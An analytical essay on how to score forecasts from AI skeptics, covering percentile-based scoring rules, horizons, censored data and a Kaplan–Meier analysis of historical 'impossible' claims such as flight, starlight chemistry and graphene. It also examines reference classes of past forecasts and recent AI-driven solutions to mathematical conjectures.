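Asking each forecaster for one expected date would be simpler, but it can't distinguish between forecasters who give any probability to never. An expected date is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. Never has no date, or an infinitely late one, so any probability of never makes the average infinite or undefined, as *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains. Someone with a 99% chance of AGI next year and a 1% chance of never would have the same expected date as A.

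Averaging instead over only the cases in which the event happens hides the doubt that a skeptic wants to express. Ruth gives a 70% chance of never, but her average date would fall within the next ten years, making her sound like an optimist.

Expected dates can't be scored at a horizon, even if everyone agrees that the event will happen someday. Suppose one forecaster gives year 5 a 90% chance and year 15 a 10% chance, for an expected date of year 6. Another also gives year 5 a 90% chance but gives year 25 the other 10%, for an expected date of year 7. Nothing that happens in the first ten years could favor one forecast over the other, but a scoring rule for expected dates would have to reward the first forecaster for saying 6 and the second for saying 7. Taggart and colleagues prove in general that no such rule exists.

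Percentiles avoid this. A forecaster's 10% date is the date by which they think the event has a 10% chance of having happened. That date is never for A, year 5 for B, year 1 for C and year 11 for D. If the 10% date comes before the horizon, it stays the same however the forecaster divides the remaining probability among later dates and never.

To score a 10% date, the scorer first moves any answer beyond the horizon, including "never", back to the horizon. The penalty is 0.1 for each year the date was too early and 0.9 for each year it was too late. If the event comes at year 4, A and D each get a penalty of 5.4, B gets 0.9 and C gets 0.3. If it hasn't come by year 10, A and D get 0, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.9.

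The median, or 50% date, is the most commonly quoted percentile, but it is a poor choice for skeptics. Anyone who gives less than a 50% chance within ten years has a median beyond the horizon, so A, B and D would all get the same score. Taggart and colleagues had a similar problem with their products. At a horizon of six months, two forecasters both had a 90% date past the horizon for about 97% of the products. One forecaster knew much more than the other, but the test showed this reliably only when repeated with 500,000 products instead of 10,000.

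Skeptics should therefore give early percentiles, such as their 5% and 25% dates. In the comments on *Broad timelines*, one reader suggested reporting three to five percentiles, which Americans already see in the test scores colleges publish. Another replied that three numbers would only confuse most people they knew. That is a fair worry about conversation with friends, but a forecast can be scored as long as the forecaster understands the numbers.

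### Choosing the horizon

The cut-off CRPS measures accuracy across every date before the horizon, so the horizon should cover the dates on which people have decisions to make. An institute that plans ten years ahead, for example, has little use for accuracy in year 40. If some dates matter more than others, Taggart and colleagues let the scorer give them more weight, and the score stays proper as long as every date before the horizon has some weight.

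The forecast period also has to be long enough for the forecasters to disagree. If B is right, A's expected penalty is 0.13 higher than B's over ten years but only 0.001 higher over two years. A two-year test would need a huge number of questions to distinguish someone who says "never" from someone who says "2 points a year".

Scorers should fix the horizon before they know the results. Otherwise, in the product simulation, someone could choose six months to make Omar look better than Muli, or twelve months to make him look worse. Metaculus applies the same principle when it averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question. The score is proper only if the weight of each day is set in advance.

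Old predictions about AI are also difficult to score because people made them in different years. By the end of 2026, a scorer has watched a prediction from 2016 for ten years and one from 2024 for only two. Jonkers and colleagues show that the scorer can handle this by cutting off each forecast at its own stopping point, provided the calendar alone decides where that point falls. A simpler option is to score every prediction over the same period, such as its first five years, and leave out those too recent to have reached the end of it.

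The main danger is a stopping point that depends on the event. If the organizers of a test stop running it because AI models have nearly passed, a scorer who records "not passed when last checked" will favor skeptics. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, also warn that common ways of reweighting cases with different stopping points can become improper when some cases never have the event. They suggest ending the calculation before the last stretch of the record, for example at the point by which 80% of the follow-up times have ended. A scorer who uses one fixed horizon for everybody doesn't need the weights.

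### Skeptics who give no numbers

One objection is that many skeptics never state a probability, let alone a whole curve. For some of them, a scorer can fairly supply one. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody will ever build AGI, which amounts to 0% at every date, the same as A. Even if they meant this as a claim about what is possible and not as a forecast, anyone who is sure that something is impossible should also be sure that it won't happen in the next ten years.

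Vaguer statements are harder to score. Suppose a skeptic says only that something is "unlikely within ten years", and a scorer takes this to mean a probability below 50%. If the event comes at year 4, the penalty could be anywhere from just above 1.5 to 6.00, depending on the curve the scorer draws. The lowest penalty comes from a curve that jumps from zero to nearly 50% at just the right moment, and the highest comes from A's curve. Because a hostile scorer and a friendly one could choose different curves, it would be more honest to publish the whole range, which would also show how vague the statement was.

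Asking a skeptic for a number, as Rabi did with Fermi, is better than guessing it. A skeptic who can't draw a probability curve may still be able to say by what year they would give the event a 5% chance of having happened. If they answer "no year", they think the chance of it ever happening is less than 5%.

Some people will refuse to give a probability because they think the evidence is too weak to support one. In a comment on *Broad timelines*, Ord describes a scientific norm of staying silent until the evidence is strong, and rejects it for AI because policymakers need whatever partial evidence there is. His view seems right for anyone already giving public advice. A person who tells a government that AGI is too far off to worry about has made a judgment about probability, and leaving out the number only makes that judgment harder to check. The same applies to a company that tells investors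 AGI is coming "soon".

A rough number is no more precise than the thinking behind it, and some of these numbers will be close to worthless. Scoring forecasts over enough questions should show this, because a forecaster who makes up numbers will do no better than someone who gives every event the same curve.

If a skeptic still won't answer, the scorer should record no forecast rather than invent one. The scores will then cover only skeptics who give numbers, for example in surveys or on forecasting sites. These skeptics may think differently from the ones who don't, so their scores can't be assumed to represent skeptics in general.

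## How long technologies called impossible took to arrive

Skeptics of earlier technologies rarely gave probabilities either, but many of their claims are now old enough to check. A scorer can at least measure the *lag*, the time from a skeptical statement to the event the skeptic called impossible or distant. In the table below, quotation marks show reported wording, and the other entries are paraphrases. Where the event hasn't happened, the last column gives the time from the statement to December 2026.

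| Date | Speaker | Statement | Kind of claim | Event | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | French Academy of Sciences | Perpetual motion is absolutely impossible | Impossibility | A working machine | Open after 251 |
| 1835 | Auguste Comte, philosopher | We shall "never" be able to study the chemistry of stars | Impossibility | Astronomers identify elements in stars, 1864 | 29 |
| 1901 | Simon Newcomb, astronomer | Carrying a person by air takes "some new metal or some new force" | Route | The Wright brothers fly, 1903 | 2.3 |
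| 1903 | New York Times | "from one million to ten million years" | Timing | The same flight | 0.2 |
| 1905 | Albert Einstein, physicist | Nothing can go faster than light | Impossibility | Something does | Open after 121 |
| 1909 | Wilbur Wright, inventor | No flying machine will ever go from New York to Paris | Impossibility | Charles Lindbergh does it, 1927 | 18 |
| 1933 | Ernest Rutherford, physicist | Power from atoms is "moonshine" | Impossibility, read broadly | First reactor, 1942 | 9 |
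| 1934 | Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls, physicists | There is no practical way to observe a neutrino | Impossibility | Detection, 1956 | 22 |
| 1937 | Lev Landau, physicist | Two-dimensional crystals can't exist | Impossibility | Graphene, 2004 | 67 |
| About 1950 | J. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists | Nuclear-powered flight is close to lunacy with existing technology | Route | A nuclear-powered bomber flies | Open after about 76 |
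| 1957 | Lee De Forest, inventor | "Man will never reach the moon" | Impossibility | Apollo 11, 1969 | 12 |
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | It may take a computer 100 years or more to beat people at Go | Timing | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 19 |
| 2004 | Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, economists | It is hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | Route | Google's cars drive on public roads, 2010 | 6 |
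| 2022 | Landgrebe and Smith | Nobody will ever build AGI | Impossibility | AGI | Open after 4 |

Ten of the fourteen events have happened, with a median lag of 15 years. That median understates the typical wait because it leaves out the four events that have not happened yet.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in survival analysis, can include the censored cases. It begins with all fourteen denials standing. Each time one fails, the share still standing falls by 1/n of its current value, where n is the number of denials under observation just before the failure. Landgrebe and Smith's claim counts for its first four years and then drops out, because its later outcome is unknown. The share still standing is 55% after 18 years and 47% after 19, so the median with the censored cases is 19 years. The share falls to 23% at 67 years, when graphene arrives, and stays there.

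Only six of the ten failed statements were claims of "never". Newcomb doubted that a particular approach would work, as did Levy and Murnane, while Hut and the New York Times estimated how long the technology would take.

### One to ten million years

*Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a New York Times editorial of October 9, 1903, predicted that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years, though people often cite it as a claim that flight was impossible. Two days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River. The writer based the estimate on birds, supposing that one with rudimentary wings would need 1,000 years to evolve easy flight and one with no wings would need 10,000. The figures for machines are a thousand times those for birds, and the writer didn't explain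 why. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial was published.

Read literally, the prediction is about timing, and even its lower figure was about five million times too long. It also depended on engineers getting around the "existing relation between weight and strength" in their materials in the meantime. The writer was plainly being sarcastic, so the figures weren't a careful estimate. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) keeps the lower figure in its headline.

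A prediction that a technology will take a million years scores the same as a prediction that it will never arrive, over any period a person could plan for. But it isn't a claim of impossibility, so it shouldn't be included when counting how often those claims fail.

The editorial also contains a better argument that people seldom quote. Its writer accepted that Langley's equations were probably right and that the machine "ought to fly as well as the average hen hawk", but argued that nobody can build a machine exactly as calculated and that a flying machine probably couldn't tolerate even small errors. This assumes that the machine has to fly correctly by itself. The Wrights gave the pilot controls, including a way to twist the wings, so he could correct errors in the air.

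Other newspaper remarks from these years are even harder to classify. In December 1897 the Washington Post declared, "It is a fact that man can't fly," according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. If the writer meant "ever", the lag was six years. But the sentence is in the present tense, and may have meant only that nobody had yet made a controlled, powered flight. A week before the Wrights flew, the New York Times urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships, according to an essay in Natural History. That was bad advice, but it included no prediction about whether or when people would fly.

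### Newcomb's argument from size

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous scientists in America, concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that the first successful flying machine would be built by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He pointed out that doubling every length of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area.

The arithmetic is correct, but lift depends on speed as well as wing area. It grows with the area multiplied by the square of the speed. Suppose someone makes every length *k* times as long. The weight grows by *k*³ and the area by *k*², so the speed has to grow by a factor *v* such that

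*k*³ = *k*² × *v*², which gives *v* = √*k*

A machine 100 times as long as the watchmaker's therefore has to fly 10 times as fast. That requires a much better engine, but it doesn't rule out a machine that carries a person.

In his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb explained that a slightly tilted surface can carry any required weight if it moves fast enough. But he worried about landing, because a pilot who slowed down would lose the lift that held the machine up. Pilots deal with this by tilting the wings up as they slow and losing the last of their speed close to the ground.

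He also overlooked the gasoline engine. In the book he asks whether a machine of steel, cloth and wire could fly "by the power of electricity or steam", but the Wrights used gasoline. Hiram Maxim, an inventor who had experimented with a large steam-powered machine, wrote in *Artificial and Natural Flight* that the gasoline engine was the only suitable kind, but had been too heavy when he first needed one. By 1901 gasoline engines were already driving cars.

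Still, Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. In 1901 he declined to give a yes or no answer on whether invention alone could produce an airship. In October 1903, according to Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that in the twentieth century natural forces would let people fly between continents faster than birds. In his 1906 book he wrote only that this was "not impossible".

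His most damaging claim in that book was that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances by air, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as anything in physics. The Wrights had already flown 24 miles in a single flight, so the lag for this claim is negative. He may not have believed the reports. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many Americans dismissed news of the Wrights because scientists such as Newcomb had already explained why flight was impossible.

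Even Wilbur Wright later underestimated airplanes, saying in 1909 that none would ever fly from New York to Paris. The reason usually quoted is that no known engine could run for four days without stopping. Flying the roughly 3,600 miles in four days means averaging less than 40 miles an hour, close to the speed of the Wrights' own early planes. Lindbergh's plane flew almost three times as fast, so its engine had to run for only 33 and a half hours.

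### What starlight could show

Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), thought people could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but would "never be able by any means to study their chemical composition" (translation from the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*). He reasoned that sight is the only sense that reaches the stars, so people could never answer a question about them that didn't reduce to visual observation.

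Comte's premise was reasonable, but he underestimated how much looking can reveal. Each chemical element absorbs light of particular colors. The gas in a star's outer layers removes those colors from the starlight passing through it, and a prism shows the gaps as dark lines. Astronomers can identify the elements by matching these lines to ones they produce in a laboratory. *Bad Philosophy* suggests that Comte assumed a chemist would need a physical sample.

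Comte could have avoided his mistake about the chemistry of stars by following his own rule. He recommended suspending judgment whenever it was unclear whether a question could be answered by visual observation, and complained that few people did so. In *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, Hearnshaw (2010) points out that the first clues about the chemistry of stars were already in print. Joseph Fraunhofer had studied the dark lines in sunlight in 1814, and by 1823 he had found that the lines differ from star to star.

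The lag depends on what counts as studying a star's composition. Gustav Kirchhoff found sodium in the Sun in 1859, 24 years after Comte's prediction. William Huggins and William Miller reported elements in other stars in 1864, after 29 years, although four of the nine they named in the star Aldebaran were wrong. Astronomers needed about a century to measure how much of each element stars contain, and Hearnshaw's subtitle uses that figure. The table uses 1864 because Comte ruled out studying the composition at all, and correctly identifying even one element begins that study.

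People who quote Comte's failed prediction usually omit that he also expected astronomers to measure the distances to some stars soon. Friedrich Bessel published the first reliable measurement three years later.

### Correct calculations and wrong conclusions

Bethe and Peierls had the physics roughly right. They calculated that a neutrino, a particle that some radioactive decays release, could typically pass through about 10¹⁶ kilometers of solid matter without interacting. But if enough neutrinos pass through a detector, a few will interact with it, and a nuclear reactor produces an enormous number. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines put a detector near a reactor in South Carolina, where about ten trillion neutrinos crossed each square centimeter every second. In 1956 they announced that they were detecting a few an hour. Bethe and Peierls had no reactor in 1934, when nobody knew that uranium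 could split.

The theory that seemed to rule out two-dimensional crystals has also largely survived. Landau and Peierls argued in the 1930s that a crystal one atom thick would be unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. In the comments on *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, one reader explains that the theory was correct for crystals of essentially infinite size but seems not to apply to finite ones. Another says that a loose sheet of graphene does tend to roll up, but that pessimists forgot someone could put it on a backing or stretch it over a frame. The theory therefore didn't rule out a useful material, which can be finite and supported.

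### Go, left turns and the Moon

When Hut made his remark about Go, Deep Blue had just beaten the world chess champion by searching huge numbers of positions. A Go player has about 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means about 4 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. It was sensible to doubt that Deep Blue's method would work for Go. AlphaGo succeeded with neural networks trained on human games and games against itself, which let it search only the promising moves.

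Hut's estimate was also less extreme than it sounds. If he meant a 50% chance within 100 years, with the same chance each year, his estimate implied about a 12% chance of a computer winning by March 2016, similar to Fermi's estimate for the chain reaction.

In a 2004 book about which jobs computers would take over, Levy and Murnane gave the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, which they thought involved too many factors for anyone to find the rules that drivers follow. Six years later, in October 2010, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people ready to take control. The lag was 16 years if only rides with nobody at the wheel count, since Waymo opened those to the public in 2020. Like Dreyfus, the two economists assumed that somebody would have to write the skill down. They may still be right that nobody can write a complete set of rules, since self-driving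 cars learn much of what they do from data. But their example was a poor guide to which tasks would stay with people.

De Forest had no such defense. *Natural History* quotes him ruling out a trip to the Moon "regardless of all future scientific advances". Only a law of nature could justify a claim that broad, and the trip violates none. In 1942, Germany had already launched a rocket capable of leaving the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit later in 1957.

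Once the space race had begun, optimists made the opposite mistake. In January 1967 the Wall Street Journal reported that most experts thought people could land on Mars by 1985. In 1980 the rocket engineer Robert Truax forecast that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000, but only three were that year. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, gave a 60% chance of a crewed Moon base by 1986. No base was built by then, so the forecast's Brier penalty is 0.36, far better than the 1.00 it would have received if RAND had given a 100% chance.

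### Denials that have held

The French Academy announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the Academy was relying on mechanics and a long record of failure. The claim that such machines are impossible has much better support now than it did in 1775.

The Academy also stopped accepting solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can solve them with a ruler and compass. Newcomb cited these problems in his article on flight as a warning that people can want something for thousands of years and never get it. But a proof rules out every possible attempt, and nobody had a comparable proof that flying machines were impossible.

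Einstein's limit comes from the energy needed to speed something up. According to his theory, an object at speed *v* has a total energy equal to its energy at rest multiplied by

1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. The factor is about 7 at 99% of the speed of light and 71 at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as the speed approaches *c*. In 2011 an Italian experiment called OPERA reported neutrinos that seemed to beat light by about 60 billionths of a second. Most physicists suspected a mistake because so many other experiments supported Einstein, and the OPERA team later traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable.

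Comte, Newcomb, Bethe and Peierls, and Landau all started from something true or nearly true, but went wrong in the step from the science to the technology. A denial can therefore have sound science behind it and still be mistaken. Human flight, for example, never required anyone to break the rule about weight and wing area. The case against a perpetual motion machine needs no such step, because the machine is supposed to produce energy from nothing, and a working one would disprove the law of conservation of energy.

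Landgrebe and Smith make a risky inference when they argue that nobody can engineer AGI because nobody can model a brain.

### Nuclear-powered bombers

Nuclear-powered bombers failed despite having clever engineers and committed funding for years. They are a counterexample to the test for skeptics proposed in the *Natural History* essay, which holds that an idea needs only those two things if it breaks no well-tested law of physics.

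The US Air Force wanted bombers that could stay in the air for days or weeks, out of reach of a surprise attack. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers*, a converted bomber made 47 flights between 1955 and 1957 with a working reactor on board. The reactor was there to test the shielding, not to power the plane, and the lined cockpit section alone weighed nearly 12 tons. General Electric later ran jet engines on nuclear heat for 64 hours, but only on an enormous test stand on the ground.

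Engineers could make a nuclear-powered plane safe for its crew or light enough to fly, but couldn't do both well. Some supporters proposed using older pilots, who would probably die of other causes before the radiation killed them. President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion. Government auditors judged that the program was at least four years from a plane that could "just barely fly". By then, long-range missiles had removed much of the reason to build one.

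Oppenheimer and the other doubters were therefore right about the technology of their time. Whether anyone could ever build a nuclear-powered bomber is still unknown, and may remain so because nobody has a good reason to try. Russia said in October 2025 that a nuclear-powered missile had flown 14,000 kilometers. A missile has no crew to shield, so the reported flight fits the view that the weight of the shielding was the main obstacle to the bomber.

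A scorer should be cautious about counting all 76 years as evidence against these bombers. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that cases leave observation for reasons unrelated to how long their events would have taken. It cannot distinguish 76 years of trying from about 15 years of trying and decades of indifference.

### How far to trust the table

Choosing different events changes the median only modestly. The median of the ten completed lags rises from 15 years to 18 if a scorer dates the failure of Comte's prediction to the first good measurements of quantities, Newcomb's to the long flights of 1905, Rutherford's to the first nuclear electricity, and Levy and Murnane's to driverless taxis.

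The choice of statements matters much more, because most of these are famous cases, like Ord's and Yudkowsky's. Adding seven more denials that have stood for over 67 years would leave slightly more than half standing in the Kaplan–Meier calculation, so there would be no median.

The lag between a prediction that a technology is impossible and its arrival also depends on when the prediction was made. If people call a technology impossible every year for a century before it arrives, the lags range from almost nothing to 100 years, with a median of about 50. A writer who wants a striking example will choose one of the last predictions, which have the shortest lags.

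Yudkowsky's suggestion in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* would shorten the lags further by removing the cases with the longest waits. He proposed that a denial of a technology probably shouldn't count as erroneous if the technology took more than about 70 years to arrive. Graphene falls just within that limit. The cutoff may be fair when judging whether a scientist should have known better, but a prediction of "never" is false even if the technology takes 71 years.

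The rows aren't independent, either. The Wrights' flight settles two of them, and the discovery that uranium can split overturned both Rutherford's denial and the one about neutrinos. Some famous wording is also unreliable. The table omits Wilbur Wright's supposed 1901 remark that flight was fifty years away because Time quotes him as saying a thousand years.

The medians of 15 and 19 years are a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. Adding them to the date of Landgrebe and Smith's book would put it between 2037 and 2041. But the 15-year median comes only from denials that proved wrong, so using it assumes that theirs will too. The 19-year median depends on how many cases like perpetual motion the table includes, and the two sides disagree about whether AGI is such a case.

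## Which past predictions AI skepticism should be compared with

The fourteen famous denials in the table have a median lag of 15 or 19 years, but people remember most of them because of how they turned out. Estimating how often new "never" predictions will fail requires a better *reference class*, a set of similar past cases that shows how often, or how fast, something happens.

### Choosing cases before checking the results

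A case should enter the reference class based on what somebody said at the time, regardless of what happened later. The scorer first writes down which statements qualify, for example "an engineer says in print that a machine will never do a certain job". The scorer then picks a source without regard to how its predictions turned out, such as every issue of one magazine from the 1950s, and includes every qualifying statement, however dull. If the machine still hasn't done the job, the statement stays in as a censored case.

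Breaking this rule can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose experts made 100 denials and 20 of them failed. If people still remember half of the failures but only one in twenty of the denials that held, a collector will find ten failures and four denials that held, the same split as in the table of fourteen. The collector would then estimate a failure rate of 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

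According to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, most arguments about whether anyone can forecast decades ahead rely on a few prescient forecasts or a few terrible ones. Open Philanthropy looked for studies with better evidence, but all the ones it found had serious limitations.

### Collections of old forecasts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions that the status quo would continue did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change, so Wise's data give no reason to trust a forecast more or less just because it is skeptical.

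Wise also found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. This counts against trusting a denial because an expert made it, and also against Clarke's law, which treats the denials of distinguished scientists as especially unreliable. But a prediction that things will stay as they are for a while is much weaker than a prediction that they can never change, so Wise's result applies more directly to "not soon" than to "never".

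In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the whole list. Using it satisfies the rule because Kahn and Wiener had fixed it 33 years before the deadline. Muehlhauser (2017) explains that eight experts graded each forecast on a five-point scale, and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45% passed. The experts gave some of their best grades to the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation.

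The scale had separate grades for "not yet" and "just wrong", so each judge could distinguish a late innovation from a hopeless one. Averaging the grades partly obscured this distinction. If four judges give a 2 ("okay") and four give a 4 ("just wrong"), the average is 3 ("not yet"), a grade none of them gave.

Nobody on the list is a skeptic, but we can add one. Suppose a skeptic had given every innovation a 0% chance of arriving by 2000. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, partly because they put 25 "less likely" ones, with chances of up to about 83%, on a separate list. Taking 90% as their forecast for each innovation, the average Brier penalties are:

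| Forecast for every innovation | All 100 (45% accurate) | Computers and communication (about 80% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Across the whole list, flatly denying every forecast and confidently accepting every one do equally badly, and both do worse than giving each forecast a 50% chance. In computing, confident optimism does best by a wide margin. Albright explains that computers had been getting more capable and cheaper for years by 1967, and continued to do so. In each of the other eight fields, fewer than about half of the forecasts were correct.

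One book is a small sample. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used 16 documents from 1964 to 2000. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and chose the documents. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space technology, and could verify 435 of them. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

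That 35% doesn't distinguish events that came at the wrong time from events that never came, but other figures in the study help to separate them. Mullins dropped 12 outliers, which left 423 forecasts. Of these, 152 came true on time, 84 came true too early or too late, and 187 have no date for coming true. Someone who had answered "never" to all 423 would already be wrong about 236, or 56%.

Mullins concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but the comparison mistakenly includes only the 236 forecasts whose events have happened. The 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from one 1964 RAND study, show how misleading this can be. Only 19 of the 58 events have a date, and those came on average six years earlier than the experts had said, which makes the experts look like pessimists. For most of the other 39, the experts were presumably too optimistic.

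The conclusion that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess is also too generous. Mullins estimated that a guess would succeed 21% of the time, but expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time. The statistical test checked only whether a method did significantly *worse* than guessing, so passing it doesn't show the method did better. Open Philanthropy itself doesn't find the 21% baseline convincing.

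The Mullins data don't match an earlier conclusion about technology forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) concluded that experts are best at predicting *if* an event will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting *when*. If that were true, a scorer could use experts to assess "never" and trend lines to assess "not soon". In the Mullins data, however, only 33% of the events that experts predicted have a date, compared with 67% of those that forecasters predicted by extending a numerical trend.

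Of these collections, only the database that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed is about AI. To compare its 95 timeline predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date for human-level AI, for example by taking the middle of a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar spread of predicted waiting times.

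This suggests that experts were guessing much like everyone else. It doesn't show that the later predictions will fail too, because people who keep saying "about twenty years" will eventually be right if AI ever arrives. Still, an optimist who dismisses skeptics because of Rutherford or Newcomb should also explain these fifteen failed predictions.

Few of the forecasts in these studies are negative:

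| Study | What got a forecast in | Negative predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | An American made it between 1890 and 1940 | Yes, that the status quo would continue |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener listed it | None |
| Mullins | It was in one of 16 documents, and Mullins could verify it | None, according to the study |
| Armstrong and Sotala | It was about AI | Yes, but not in the analysis of the 95 dates |

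The "none" for Mullins may be slightly wrong, because Open Philanthropy quotes a forecast from the study's spreadsheet that large corporate farms with absentee owners would *not* account for a significant number of farms between 1983 and 2000. But a few cases like this wouldn't help much, and none of the four studies measures how often people who say "never" turn out to be wrong. Someone could build a set of such predictions by searching old newspapers for phrases such as "will never" and checking whether each prediction held. Until then, a scorer has to use the rate for something similar.

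### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are attractive for this purpose because they are precise and usually have a known date of origin. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

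AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, so conjectures that were still open in 2020 stayed in the sample as censored cases.

The resulting curve is close to an exponential one with a half-life of 117 years:

share still open after *t* years = 2^(−*t*/117)

Half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years has the same chance of being resolved in the next ten years as one posed last week, about 6%.

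In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and remarked that its age suggested it probably wouldn't be solved soon. The curve would have put the chance of a solution within 14 years at 8%. The problem was solved in the fourteenth year, but one such case doesn't show that the 8% estimate was wrong.

Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. They may also be more likely to remember especially hard conjectures, which would make it too long for ordinary ones. There is also little data on the longest waits. Nobody knows how much these errors cancel out, so the estimate of 117 years is much less precise than it looks.

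The study can't provide a probability of "never." An exponential curve falls toward zero, so using one assumes that somebody eventually settles every conjecture. The measured curve reaches zero at 750 years, but only because somebody had resolved the conjecture with the longest record in the sample. Mathematicians can also settle a conjecture by disproving it, whereas failing to build a machine doesn't settle whether it can be built.

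### When the rate changes

The list stops in 2020, so it leaves out the mathematical results of 2026. In May of that year an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture from 1946. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Williams notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November, on the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

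Using these four problems to show that the old rate no longer holds breaks the rule, since they are on the list because AI solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a rate, we need a list of problems fixed beforehand.

One such list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. They include the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) mentions in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. At the old rate, we would expect one of the seven to be solved by the end of 2025, and one was, the Poincaré conjecture. Two of the remaining six were solved in 2026. If each had a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year would be about 1 in 2,000. Anyone who picks this list today already knows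 the result, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests, but it is still hard to believe that the rate stayed the same.

Adamczewski and Bloom provide a cleaner test. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Erdős, and in August 2026 he selected 68 of the 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models then tried all 68 without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. At the old rate, all the world's mathematicians together would solve about 0.4 of 68 conjectures in a year. Two solutions from one model suggest that conjectures are now being solved faster, though two is a small number and the other 66 problems went unsolved.

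The kind of problem can affect how quickly problems are solved as much as AI does. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the wave of AI solutions began. The site had just under 1,000 problems by then, and at Bergal's rate even 1,000 open problems would have produced only about ten solutions in that time. Some of the 111 solutions were rediscoveries of old proofs, but many Erdős problems are obscure and may have stayed open mostly because few people had tried them. These problems also suit AI unusually well, because most are in areas such as number theory and combinatorics, where language models have done best.

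A forecaster can allow for a new rate by counting fast years as more than one year each. If conjectures fall *k* times as fast after some date, then

share still open = 2^(−(*t*₁ + *kt*₂)/117)

where *t*₁ is the number of years before the change and *t*₂ the number after it. Take conjectures from 2000, and suppose that from the end of 2026 they fall ten times as fast. By the end of 2036 they will have had 26 ordinary years and ten fast ones, which count as 100. About 47% would still be open, compared with 81% at the old rate. The factor of ten is only an illustration, since a single year of results is too little to estimate it from.

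The scorer should calculate separate rates for separate calendar periods. Adding the new solutions to Bergal's curve would hide most of the change, because the curve sorts conjectures by age and AI solved problems of every age in the same few months. The rate could fall again if, as Bloom hoped from the start, modern methods clear up the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones.

### One claim in four classes

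Suppose a skeptic narrows Landgrebe and Smith's claim about crows to a prediction that we can score: "No robot will solve unfamiliar puzzles as well as a crow by the end of 2036." This prediction belongs to at least four reference classes: predictions by experts that something won't happen, predictions about goals that an organized research field is pursuing, predictions about problems that nobody knows how to solve, and predictions about AI milestones.

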